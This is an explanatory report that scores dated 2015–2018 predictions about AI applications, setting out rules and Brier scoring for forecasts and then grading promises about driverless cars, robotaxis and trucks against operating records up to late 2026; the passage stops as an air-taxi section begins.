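# Predictions about AI applications from 2015 to 2018, scored against what happened

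## How a prediction about AI can be scored

Between 2015 and 2018, companies, researchers and journalists made many dated predictions about AI. They predicted that cars would drive themselves, small electric aircraft would carry commuters over traffic, software would find new drugs, robots would operate on patients without a surgeon controlling them, and programs would write screenplays. Most of the dates have now passed, so anyone can check what happened. Scoring the predictions requires rules, because two people can read the same prediction and honestly disagree about whether it came true.

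The predictions followed a run of research results. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. It used deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large sets of examples. The method soon improved speech recognition and translation as well. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.

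The dated promises were made while investment in AI was rising quickly. Worldwide corporate investment, including acquisitions, share offerings and private funding, rose from $14.57 billion in 2013 to $33.82 billion in 2016 and $79.62 billion in 2018, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The McKinsey Global Institute, which also counted what large technology firms spent on their own research, put the 2016 figure at $26 billion to $39 billion, three times the level in 2013. It added that few firms outside the technology sector had deployed AI at scale.

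### What a scoreable claim contains

A judge can score a claim only if it specifies an event, a deadline, a place and a scale. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives a 1964 forecast as an example of one too imprecise to judge. The forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The deadline is clear enough, but the forecast names no place, "many" gives no usable scale, and it is unclear whether a machine that passes IQ tests and does nothing else would count.

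In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an online list from August 2026, includes the claim. The event, place and deadline are clear, but the scale is loose, since "all but end" could mean that 80% of households give up their cars, or 99%. The prediction fails on either reading, because owning a car is still normal in Los Angeles and Houston. As Muehlhauser points out, a judge can settle even an imprecise forecast when every reasonable reading gives the same answer.

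A precise claim can still be impossible to check if nobody kept the right record. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Each prediction therefore needs a resolution criterion, the observable fact that decides whether it came true. The criterion for a commercial air taxi includes type certification, which is a regulator's approval of the aircraft's design, and the criterion for a drug is the result of a clinical trial.

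### Capability, deployment and two ways of reading

A capability claim predicts that a machine will be able to do a task, perhaps only in a laboratory or a demonstration. A deployment claim predicts that the machine will be in ordinary use, on sale or in service, at a stated scale. People often confuse the two, as they have with a well-known quotation from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original and found that Simon expected machines to have this capability "technologically", but expected people to keep their advantage "economically" in work such as handling rough terrain or dealing with others face to face. Simon's capability claim was wrong by a wide margin, but he did not predict in that passage that human work would end.

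The 2016 survey of AI researchers, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked when tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, noted that completing a task shows it was feasible, but that a task can be feasible without anyone having done it. A judge who looks only at public results will therefore tend to undercount capabilities.

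Even after a judge has sorted a claim into one type or the other, its wording can usually be read strictly or generously. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But headcount measures deployment, while "do better" is a claim about capability. On a generous reading, the right test would compare software and doctors on the same scans. There is still a case for using headcount, since the advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if hospitals were about to need fewer of them. Hinton's claim about capability and his implied claim about demand for radiologists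 should therefore be scored separately.

An older prediction led to a similar dispute. The novelist Robert Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reported an exercise that marked this as incorrect, and a reader objected. Heinlein was right by 1961 if a person in orbit counts as space travel, but wrong if "travel" means that ordinary people buy tickets.

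### Errors and verdicts

A prediction is an optimistic error if the event came later than the forecaster said, or has not come, and a pessimistic error if it came sooner. The terms refer only to speed, so someone who wrongly predicted mass unemployment from AI by 2020 made an optimistic error, however gloomy the forecast. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, revisited in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), contains a likely pessimistic error. The median respondent expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven with a million-dollar prize for each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that formal validation could take several years.

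Every prediction in the sections on particular fields gets one of six verdicts, as things stood in December 2026:

- Met on time: the event happened by the deadline, at the place and scale stated.
- Met late: the event happened as described, after the deadline.
- Met in a narrower form: something happened that satisfies only a generous reading, for example in fewer places or on a smaller scale. If it also came late, the last column of the table gives the delay.
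- Not met: the deadline has passed and the event has not happened on any fair reading.
- Came early: the event arrived clearly before the date the forecaster expected, or before a date that the forecaster had ruled out. A claim of the form "by 2021" that comes true in 2019 is simply met on time.
- Not yet due: the deadline lies after December 2026 and the event has not happened.

Each of those sections ends with a short table. Three predictions from outside the five fields show the table's format. The chess entry comes from a talk Simon gave in 1957, and IBM's Deep Blue settled it in 1997 by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

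| Who | When | What | Deadline | Verdict | Years late or early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer is the world's chess champion | 1967 | Met late | 30 late |
| Robert Heinlein | 1949 | Space travel | Well before 1999 | Met in a narrower form | On time |
| AI researchers (survey median) | 2024 | AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 | Came early, if the 2026 solution stands | About 28 early |

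### The Brier score

A forecaster who gives probabilities allows a finer measurement. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an incentive to hedge or to play whatever scoring system their employer used. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, the score is the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

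B = (1/n) × [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)²]

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose someone made the three forecasts below in 2018, all for the end of 2021, and only the drug forecast came true. The events and outcomes are invented.

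| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain drug enters human trials | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A certain air taxi carries paying passengers | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| A certain robot operates on a patient alone | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. Nearly all of that comes from the air taxi. A bolder forecaster who put 100% on the drug and the air taxi and 0% on the robot would have been right two times out of three, but would have scored 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything, and Levermore notes that it is about the average score for random guesses between 0% and 100%.

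Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting certainty. Brier remarked that a forecaster who reported only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

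A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Brier scored ten real rain forecasts and got 0.19, on a scale that runs to 2 because the original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain". Halving gives roughly 0.1 on the modern scale. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who knew only that rate and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The difference between the two modern scores measures the forecaster's skill. A raw score can't be used alone to measure skill because it depends on the questions. Forecasting the average rate every time scores about 0.05, which looks excellent, if an event happens 5% of the time, but 0.25 if it happens half the time. Slides hosted by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warn against comparing Brier scores from different samples for this reason.

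### Calibration, and what a bare date leaves out

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained half the time when the forecaster gave rain a chance of 80% or more, and 40% of the time when the forecaster said 60% to 79%. Rain was more frequent when the forecaster gave it a higher chance, so the forecaster had some skill, but these probabilities were too high. Good calibration doesn't prove insight, since anyone can be perfectly calibrated about a fair coin by giving heads a 50% chance.

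Most of the claims from 2015 to 2018 came with a date but no probability, so they can be marked right or wrong but cannot be given a Brier score. This limits what we can learn from the ones that failed. "By 2021" may express near-certainty, a slightly better than even chance, or a target that a chief executive has set for the engineers. If half of a person's dated claims come true, that is a poor record for someone who was 90% sure of each and a very good one for someone who was 50% sure, as Muehlhauser observes, and without the probabilities nobody can tell which it is. A miss scores 0.81 on the Brier scale at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. The 2016 survey asked researchers for the years by which a task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, and those three dates show how unsure each respondent was.

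### Why a collection of quotations has no error rate

People remember failed predictions more often than successful ones, which can make forecasters seem much less accurate than they were. Suppose forecasters make 1,000 dated predictions and 800 come true. Years later, writers still quote one in five of the misses and one in a hundred of the hits. Someone who collects every quoted prediction will find 40 misses and 8 hits, a failure rate of 83%, when the true rate was 20%.

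Keenable's list is an extreme case because it includes a claim only if the deadline passed without the predicted event. It holds 29 claims by 29 people, and would contain no hits even if forecasters were right 99 times in 100. Keenable is open about this and describes the list as "not an exhaustive census". The total also depends on the counting rule. One version has six predictions, another has 23 people, and counting statements instead of people gives 44, including six from Elon Musk.

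The entry rule also skews Keenable's finding that only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic. Optimistic errors become eligible as soon as their deadline passes, while large pessimistic ones wait for decades. The researchers who predicted that a great mathematical problem would be solved in 2054 seem to have been far too pessimistic, but their forecast cannot qualify for another 28 years. When Todd scored several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months, without requiring that they had failed, most were too pessimistic, and mainly the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The two results cover different periods and questions, so they do not contradict each other, but they show how much the answer can depend on how forecasts are collected.

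Other collections have milder versions of the fault. AI Forecast Ledger includes both hits and misses, and reports that one of five settled forecasts came true, but it sets out to log the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Muehlhauser concluded that a set of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI might be "a heavily biased sample", mostly because the forecasts had been easy for the collectors to find. Accurate forecasts attract little notice, so they are unlikely to appear on lists of famous predictions. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, for example, the median respondent predicted that the best system would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the result was 40.7%.

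The usual remedy is to choose the forecasters first and then include everything they predicted. Karnofsky had researchers score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein because none of them was famous merely for having been right. Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher conclusion about futurists in general, so choosing forecasters first does not settle how accurate futurists are. An even better method is to score a list that the forecaster fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published such a list on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every New Year's Day for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) is the fifth of these reviews.

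The company and press predictions in the next five sections had no such list behind them. Each one had to carry a date, come from the years 2015 to 2018, have been publicly reported at the time, and be traceable to the person or company that made it. Traceability matters because people may dispute quotes attributed to them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and writers have repeated the line ever since. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. These four conditions keep out invented and undated claims, but the selection is still skewed towards people whom reporters wanted to quote. The tables can therefore show how particular promises fared and by how many years they missed, but not what share of all AI predictions from those years failed.

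## Driverless cars and trucks: company promises against operating records

Between 2015 and 2018, nearly every large carmaker and several technology and ride-hailing companies made dated promises about self-driving cars. Many used the automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineering society. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set areas and conditions, such as one city in clear weather, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. No privately owned car can yet drive itself everywhere, but robotaxis now carry paying passengers with no driver on board. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, provides nearly all robotaxi rides in the United States.

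### Private cars and taxi fleets

Promises about driverless cars for private owners are much harder to keep than promises about driverless taxis. A private car has to work almost anywhere its owner might go, while a taxi company can turn down trips outside the streets it has tested.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made the best-known promise about private cars. In September 2015 he told the Danish newspaper *Børsen* that a fully autonomous Tesla would be ready by 2018 and that regulators might need one to three more years to approve it. The 2018 date was two years sooner than he had estimated less than a year earlier, according to Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that gives a press source for each entry. In October 2016 Musk also said that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls, but the drive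 did not happen by then.

Other carmakers also promised private cars, but they meant different things by "autonomous". Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* collected their definitions in March 2017. Toyota promised for 2020 a car that could join and leave a highway and change lanes by itself. Nissan promised for the same year a car that could cross city intersections and handle heavy traffic without the driver stepping in, which is much harder because of pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans. BMW promised both highway and city driving for 2021. In July 2016, Volvo stated an "ambition" to have a car that could drive itself on the highway by 2021. Toyota's promise was the easiest to keep, and VentureBeat called the company one of the most sceptical carmakers.

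Ford made the most prominent promise about taxis. In August 2016 its chief executive, Mark Fields, announced a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and expected to wait several more years before selling one to the public. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*, published the next day, quoted Fields as saying that five years earlier people would have called anyone who predicted such an announcement "crazy or nuts or both". BMW planned both to sell its 2021 model, the iNext, and to run it as a taxi fleet.

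A month after Ford's announcement, John Zimmer of Lyft predicted in an essay that autonomous vehicles would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would nearly end. GM told investors in November 2017 that it would launch a driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019. The start-up nuTonomy aimed to have robotaxi fleets in ten cities worldwide by 2020.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, told a TED conference in March 2015 that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team intended to make the licence unnecessary. By May 2019 he was speaking of "30 to 50 years", according to a Rodney Brooks post quoted in New Savanna's *AGI is on the way, NOT!* (2020). A University of Maryland page on autonomous vehicles records a Google plan to offer its driverless car to the public in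 2020. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in October 2017 that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years.

In 2016 Business Insider's research arm forecast 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. The report defined a self-driving car as one that could steer, accelerate and brake with limited or no help from a driver, which includes cars that combine lane-keeping with cruise control. Toyota, Honda and others had fitted such systems to millions of family cars by 2020, so the forecast probably came true under its own definition. Most readers probably pictured cars with no one in the driver's seat, and by that definition the forecast was too high by almost the full 10 million.

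### Brooks's list, read strictly and generously

On 27 March 2017 Brooks copied a web page of industry executives' predictions onto a slide that he has used in talks ever since. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts 20 predictions, of which 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025, and says that none of them has come true, even late. Orange arrows on the slide mark the predictions that companies later took back (Brooks 2023, *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*). Brooks copied the page before anyone knew which predictions would fail, so the slide avoids the main fault of Keenable's list, but it still over-represents people whom journalists found worth reporting.

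Brooks's count of zero depends partly on a strict definition of "driverless". Every US robotaxi company has used remote assistance, in which staff advise a car from a distance when it signals for help. Brooks argues that Level 4 was supposed to mean cars that could operate without this help. The SAE standard is more lenient. Its 2021 revision allows remote staff to advise a Level 4 car as long as they don't drive it. But that revision came after the promises, and few people who heard them in 2016 would have expected the cars to rely on remote staff.

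Brooks probably copied Driverless Future's page, so its entries allow a second count. Six of them could count as correct if a judge accepts remote assistance, treats a taxi ride as a car "on the market", and counts any company's success when the prediction named no company. Two executives at Ford, one at GM and one at Volkswagen expected self-driving cars by 2019 or 2020 without naming a company, and by then Waymo was carrying some passengers in a suburb of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. The chairman of Daimler and the US transportation secretary gave dates of 2025, when robotaxis were operating in several American and Chinese cities, though the secretary had said "all over the world".

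A generous judge might therefore raise the score from zero to about six out of 18. All six are predictions about the industry as a whole, so they needed only one company to succeed somewhere. The promises companies made about their own products between 2015 and 2017, including those from Tesla, Ford, BMW, Audi, Nissan and nuTonomy, still missed their dates.

### Uber, Cruise and the first driverless rides

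On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. US accident investigators found that the software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber's engineers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. In December 2020 Uber gave up its self-driving unit and handed the buyer $400 million in cash along with it (Brooks 2021, *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*).

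Waymo began carrying some passengers without a driver in Chandler, Arizona, in 2019, and opened the service to the public in October 2020. The service was tiny. Brooks reported that Waymo aimed to reach 100 rides a week by the end of that year. Waymo also kept remote overseers and would not say how many cars each one watched, so outsiders could not tell how much labour it saved by removing the driver. Even so, the Chandler service made Huang's prediction, and a weak version of Urmson's, come true on time.

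GM's subsidiary Cruise was meant to start its driverless service in San Francisco in 2019. That year its chief executive, Dan Ammann, postponed the launch to allow much more testing, in a statement that Emerj quotes. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in part of the city in June 2022 and expanded quickly. Brooks took almost 40 rides with Cruise in 2023, and on one of them the car froze in the middle of an intersection in the path of an oncoming vehicle, according to Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*

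In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then hit them too and dragged them. Cruise was not open with the authorities about the dragging. GM suspended the service within weeks and closed it in December 2024. GM kept its promise about three years late, on a smaller scale than it had described, and for little more than a year.

The other carmakers also fell short of their promises. Ford had put $1 billion into the start-up Argo AI to build its driving system, but Argo closed in October 2022. BMW launched the iNext on schedule in 2021, under the name iX, as an electric car that needs a driver. Toyota came closest. In April 2021 it began selling a system in Japan that could follow a route along a highway, change lanes and take the exit, but only with a driver watching. Zimmer's prediction that most Lyft rides would be driverless was also far off.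 Lyft reported almost 250 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, while all of Waymo's paid rides, at half a million a week, would come to 6.5 million a quarter.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. According to Brooks's January 2026 review, Musk spoke in October of having 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but in November he spoke only of doubling the fleet, to about 60. Musk had also named six more cities for 2025, but Tesla was not operating in any of them when the year ended. By October Tesla had reported at least seven accidents.

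In December 2025, Teslas were reported to be driving around Austin with nobody on board, but the service for paying customers still used safety monitors. In the mid-2026 review *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still refused to count Tesla's taxis as driverless because each had a person in a front seat or a chase car close behind. Brooks has long criticized Musk, but this objection is factual, and Tesla has not yet removed the driver if it still pays someone to follow a taxi in a second car.

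Zoox, which Amazon owns, has built the kind of vehicle Ford promised, with no steering wheel or pedals. At the end of 2025, it was giving applicants free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. By mid-2026 its service covered more of San Francisco, but Brooks judged that it was still not really available to the public.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo served five US cities at the end of 2025 and tripled that number in the next ten months. It served 14 in early September, after adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and 15 by mid-November (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Other counts differ because some treat San Francisco and San José as one area. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto 2026) gives 13 operating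 areas for the same week in November.

The fleet has grown almost as fast. The 2025 vehicle figures below come from an outside estimate that Brooks cites. The 2026 figure comes from a safety recall that covered every Waymo car, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date | US cities | Vehicles | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 | About 1,800 (August) | 250,000 (April) |
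| November 2026 | 15 | 4,488 | Over 500,000 |

Waymo aimed for one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 and will almost certainly miss that target. It announced 500,000 in late March, and on 17 November a spokesperson still said "over half a million". FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimates that the number in November was between 550,000 and 700,000, since the fleet and its mileage had both grown. It expects Waymo's next official figure, due in early 2027, to be about 650,000, with only a 10% chance of more than 880,000. Waymo looks just as far from its reported target of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), since in November it had little more than half that number. Even the leading company, with years of operating data, is still too optimistic about dates less than a year away.

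California gives the clearest view of the service because its regulator publishes data. Hubbard (2026) analysed the figures for July to September 2026 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year before. But quarterly rides fell by 3% from the previous quarter while mileage rose by 18%, and 47.9% of all miles had no passenger, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or that cars were driving around areas it had not yet opened. Human taxi drivers also drive empty miles, but if Waymo's share stays near half, the fare for each passenger mile will have to cover the cost of driving almost two.

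### What the crash figures can support

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the same quarter, down from 291. The 201 collisions amount to 6.0 per million miles, Waymo's lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such data. The figure includes any contact, however slight, so it can't be fairly compared with police records of human crashes, which leave out most scrapes.

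A fair comparison would count only crashes that both driverless car companies and human drivers would report, on similar roads. Waymo's researchers attempted this in 2025, using 56.7 million driverless miles, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the result, but the gap is large enough that modest changes to the benchmark would not remove it. The study does not establish whether driverless technology reduces deaths, because human driving would produce fewer than one death on average over that distance.

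### Driverless trucks

Many investors thought long-distance trucks would be easier to automate than cars, because highways have no pedestrians and few junctions. In October 2016 a truck from Otto, a start-up that Uber had just bought, carried beer across Colorado while the driver sat in the sleeping berth. Uber closed the truck programme less than two years later.

Regular freight runs with an empty cab began much later. Aurora, which Urmson leads and which took over Uber's self-driving unit, planned to launch in late 2024 and started runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. By then another company, Kodiak, was running driverless trucks on private roads in the oil fields of West Texas. At the end of 2025 the United States still had only a small number of driverless trucks, mostly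 in Texas, while Waymo's cars were giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

Driverless trucks may be behind taxis because stopping on a highway is harder and riskier. A loaded truck at 65 miles an hour takes about 525 feet to stop, compared with about 316 for a car, so its sensors have to recognise obstacles from much further away. A driverless taxi that can't work out what to do on a city street can usually stop and wait for advice, but a truck that stops in a highway lane creates a serious danger. The 2016 survey of AI researchers also included a predicted date for truck driving, which a later section scores.

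### What took the time

Cars could already handle most ordinary driving when the companies made their promises. The remaining work was on situations that are rare for any one driver but common across a fleet. Suppose a police officer waves traffic through a red light once in every 100,000 miles of driving. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter this about once in eight years. Waymo's fleet, which was driving about 6 million miles a week by late November 2026, would encounter it about 60 times a week, so errors in handling it could make the news regularly. Brooks adds that many of the situations that delayed companies were not very rare, and calls some of them "pretty common aspects of normal driving".

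Freeway construction zones, one such situation, were still causing problems in 2026. Waymo stopped its freeway rides on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents. In June it recalled thousands of vehicles because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It resumed freeway rides at the end of July.

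Then three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The November recall of all 4,488 cars covered closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the Highway 101 incidents, but it had known about the problem for at least five months, and its first repair had not solved it.

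A company also has to show that its cars are safe, which takes a surprising number of miles. American drivers kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had a true death rate of r per mile, the chance that it would cover m miles without a death is about e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that its rate is below one per 100 million, the fleet needs a deathless run long enough that a fleet at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of managing it:

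e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/r = 300 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published a calculation of how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. By early 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads in more than ten years. At its November 2026 pace, it would need about 50 weeks to drive 300 million. A single death would lengthen the required distance, and after a major software change the old miles might no longer count. Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to gather evidence about them, which is why Waymo's comparison could provide some evidence about serious injuries after 56.7 million miles.

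Waymo repeats much of this work in every new city. Staff first drive the streets to build detailed three-dimensional maps of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, which the car compares with what its sensors detect. Waymo then runs closed-course trials, tests in phases on public roads, and opens the service gradually. For much of 2025 Brooks saw Waymo cars with human drivers all along the peninsula between San Francisco and San José, and in November Waymo announced driverless operation throughout that corridor, an area of 260 square miles. Different weather requires another round of testing. None of the five cities Waymo served at the start of 2026 regularly gets heavy snow, but Denver, where service opened in September, does.

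The service areas that *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists for September 2026 are still small. They add up to roughly 1,600 square miles, less than a tenth of 1% of the country, although many people live there. In 2013 Nissan claimed that its cars, unlike Google's, would not need detailed 3D maps. A taxi company can start with a map of 50 square miles, but a private car that goes wherever its owner wants would need either the ability Nissan claimed or an up-to-date map of the whole road network.

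### How remote assistance works

Even inside a mapped area, a car meets situations its software cannot resolve. It then slows or stops and sends a request with camera images to an operations centre. A person looks at the images and gives an instruction, which the car carries out with its own steering and braking. Brooks gives the examples of telling a car to ignore a missing green light because the power is out, or to turn left instead of right.

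In November 2025 Brooks saw what was probably such a request outside his house, on a steep, narrow San Francisco street. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past its side, and an empty Waymo car tried three times to squeeze through. Brooks stood in front of the car to protect the delivery driver. After a long pause the car turned partway round, stopped for a few seconds, and drove off up the hill. Brooks inferred that a remote worker had marked a spot for it to drive to. A human driver would have seen the problem at once and could have talked to the people in the street.

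Waymo also uses customer agents, who talk to passengers, and gig workers, who earn around $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. All these helpers reduce the saving from having no driver, so the size of the saving depends on how often the cars need them.

In January 2026, Brooks reported a belief that cars needed remote advice "every few miles". The regulator's data suggest they need it much less often. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California from July to September 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one for every 206 miles. The count may leave out advice that cars received without stopping, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so Waymo's need for remote staff was growing in proportion to its mileage.

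### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut began in San Francisco in the late morning and spread across large parts of the city by nightfall, knocking out traffic lights. Drivers there must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do the same. But many of the cars remained stopped at intersections, and where several Waymo routes met, they blocked all traffic.

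Brooks quotes Waymo's explanation that a car at a dark signal would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had added this check as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. Its cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. If 1,000 cars averaged 12 miles an hour and sent one request per 206 miles, they would send about 58 requests an hour. At 30 seconds per request, one worker could answer them all in about half an hour. If each car then reached a dark signal every ten minutes and asked for confirmation half the time, the cars would send 3,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 25 workers busy. Five workers could answer only 600 of them, leaving 2,400 unanswered after the first hour.

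On an ordinary day, Waymo's cars run into difficulty mostly independently of each other, so their requests for help are spread out and a small team can serve a large fleet. A power cut puts every car in difficulty at once, and each car waiting for an answer holds up the traffic behind it, including other Waymo cars. The company eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

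Waymo's remedy was to send information about power cuts to the whole fleet, so that the cars could proceed more decisively, and to keep training police and firefighters. It had already trained more than 25,000 of them. Brooks described the check as a leftover debugging feature and was uneasy that Waymo would fix a staffing problem by removing a safeguard. Waymo can reply that the cars crossed most of the dark signals correctly, and that a check that stalls cars in an intersection is also dangerous. But it learned how the safeguard behaved in a large power cut only after the cars were in public service, and Brooks asked what would happen in an earthquake, which could also take down the mobile network. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were again part of an hours-long traffic jam, as crowds gathered near the Golden Gate Bridge for the fireworks.

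### Verdicts

Where a promise was not met, the last column gives the number of years since the deadline.

| Who | When | What | Deadline | Verdict | Years late or early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Fully autonomous private car, ready and approved | 2018 for the car, 2021 for approval | Not met | 5 so far |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | Driverless cars make a licence unnecessary | About 2020 | Met in a narrower form (one suburb) | On time |
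| Toyota | 2015 | Private car that drives itself on highways | 2020 | Met in a narrower form (driver must watch) | About 1 late |
| Business Insider | 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars | 2020 | Met in a narrower form (driver assistance) | On time |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Taxi-fleet car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Not met | 5 so far |
| BMW | 2016 | Self-driving iNext, for private owners and taxi fleets | 2021 | Not met | 5 so far |
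| Volvo | 2016 | Private car that drives itself on highways | 2021 | Not met | 5 so far |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Not met | 5 so far |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Not met | 1 so far |
| Nissan | By 2017 | Private car that handles city traffic without the driver | 2020 | Not met | 6 so far |
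| GM | 2017 | Driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Met in a narrower form (Cruise, since closed) | About 3 late |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2017 | Fully autonomous cars on the road | 2021 | Met in a narrower form (one suburb) | On time |

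## Air taxis: launch dates against aircraft certification

In December 2020, Uber gave up its plan to fly commuters over traffic, the same month it gave up its self-driving cars. Uber had first set out the plan in *Fast-Forwarding to a Future of On-Demand Urban Air Transportation* (2016), a white paper of nearly 100 pages. It would use eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically like helicopters. Most of the designs would cruise on wings, which takes much less energy than staying up on rotors.

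### Uber's case

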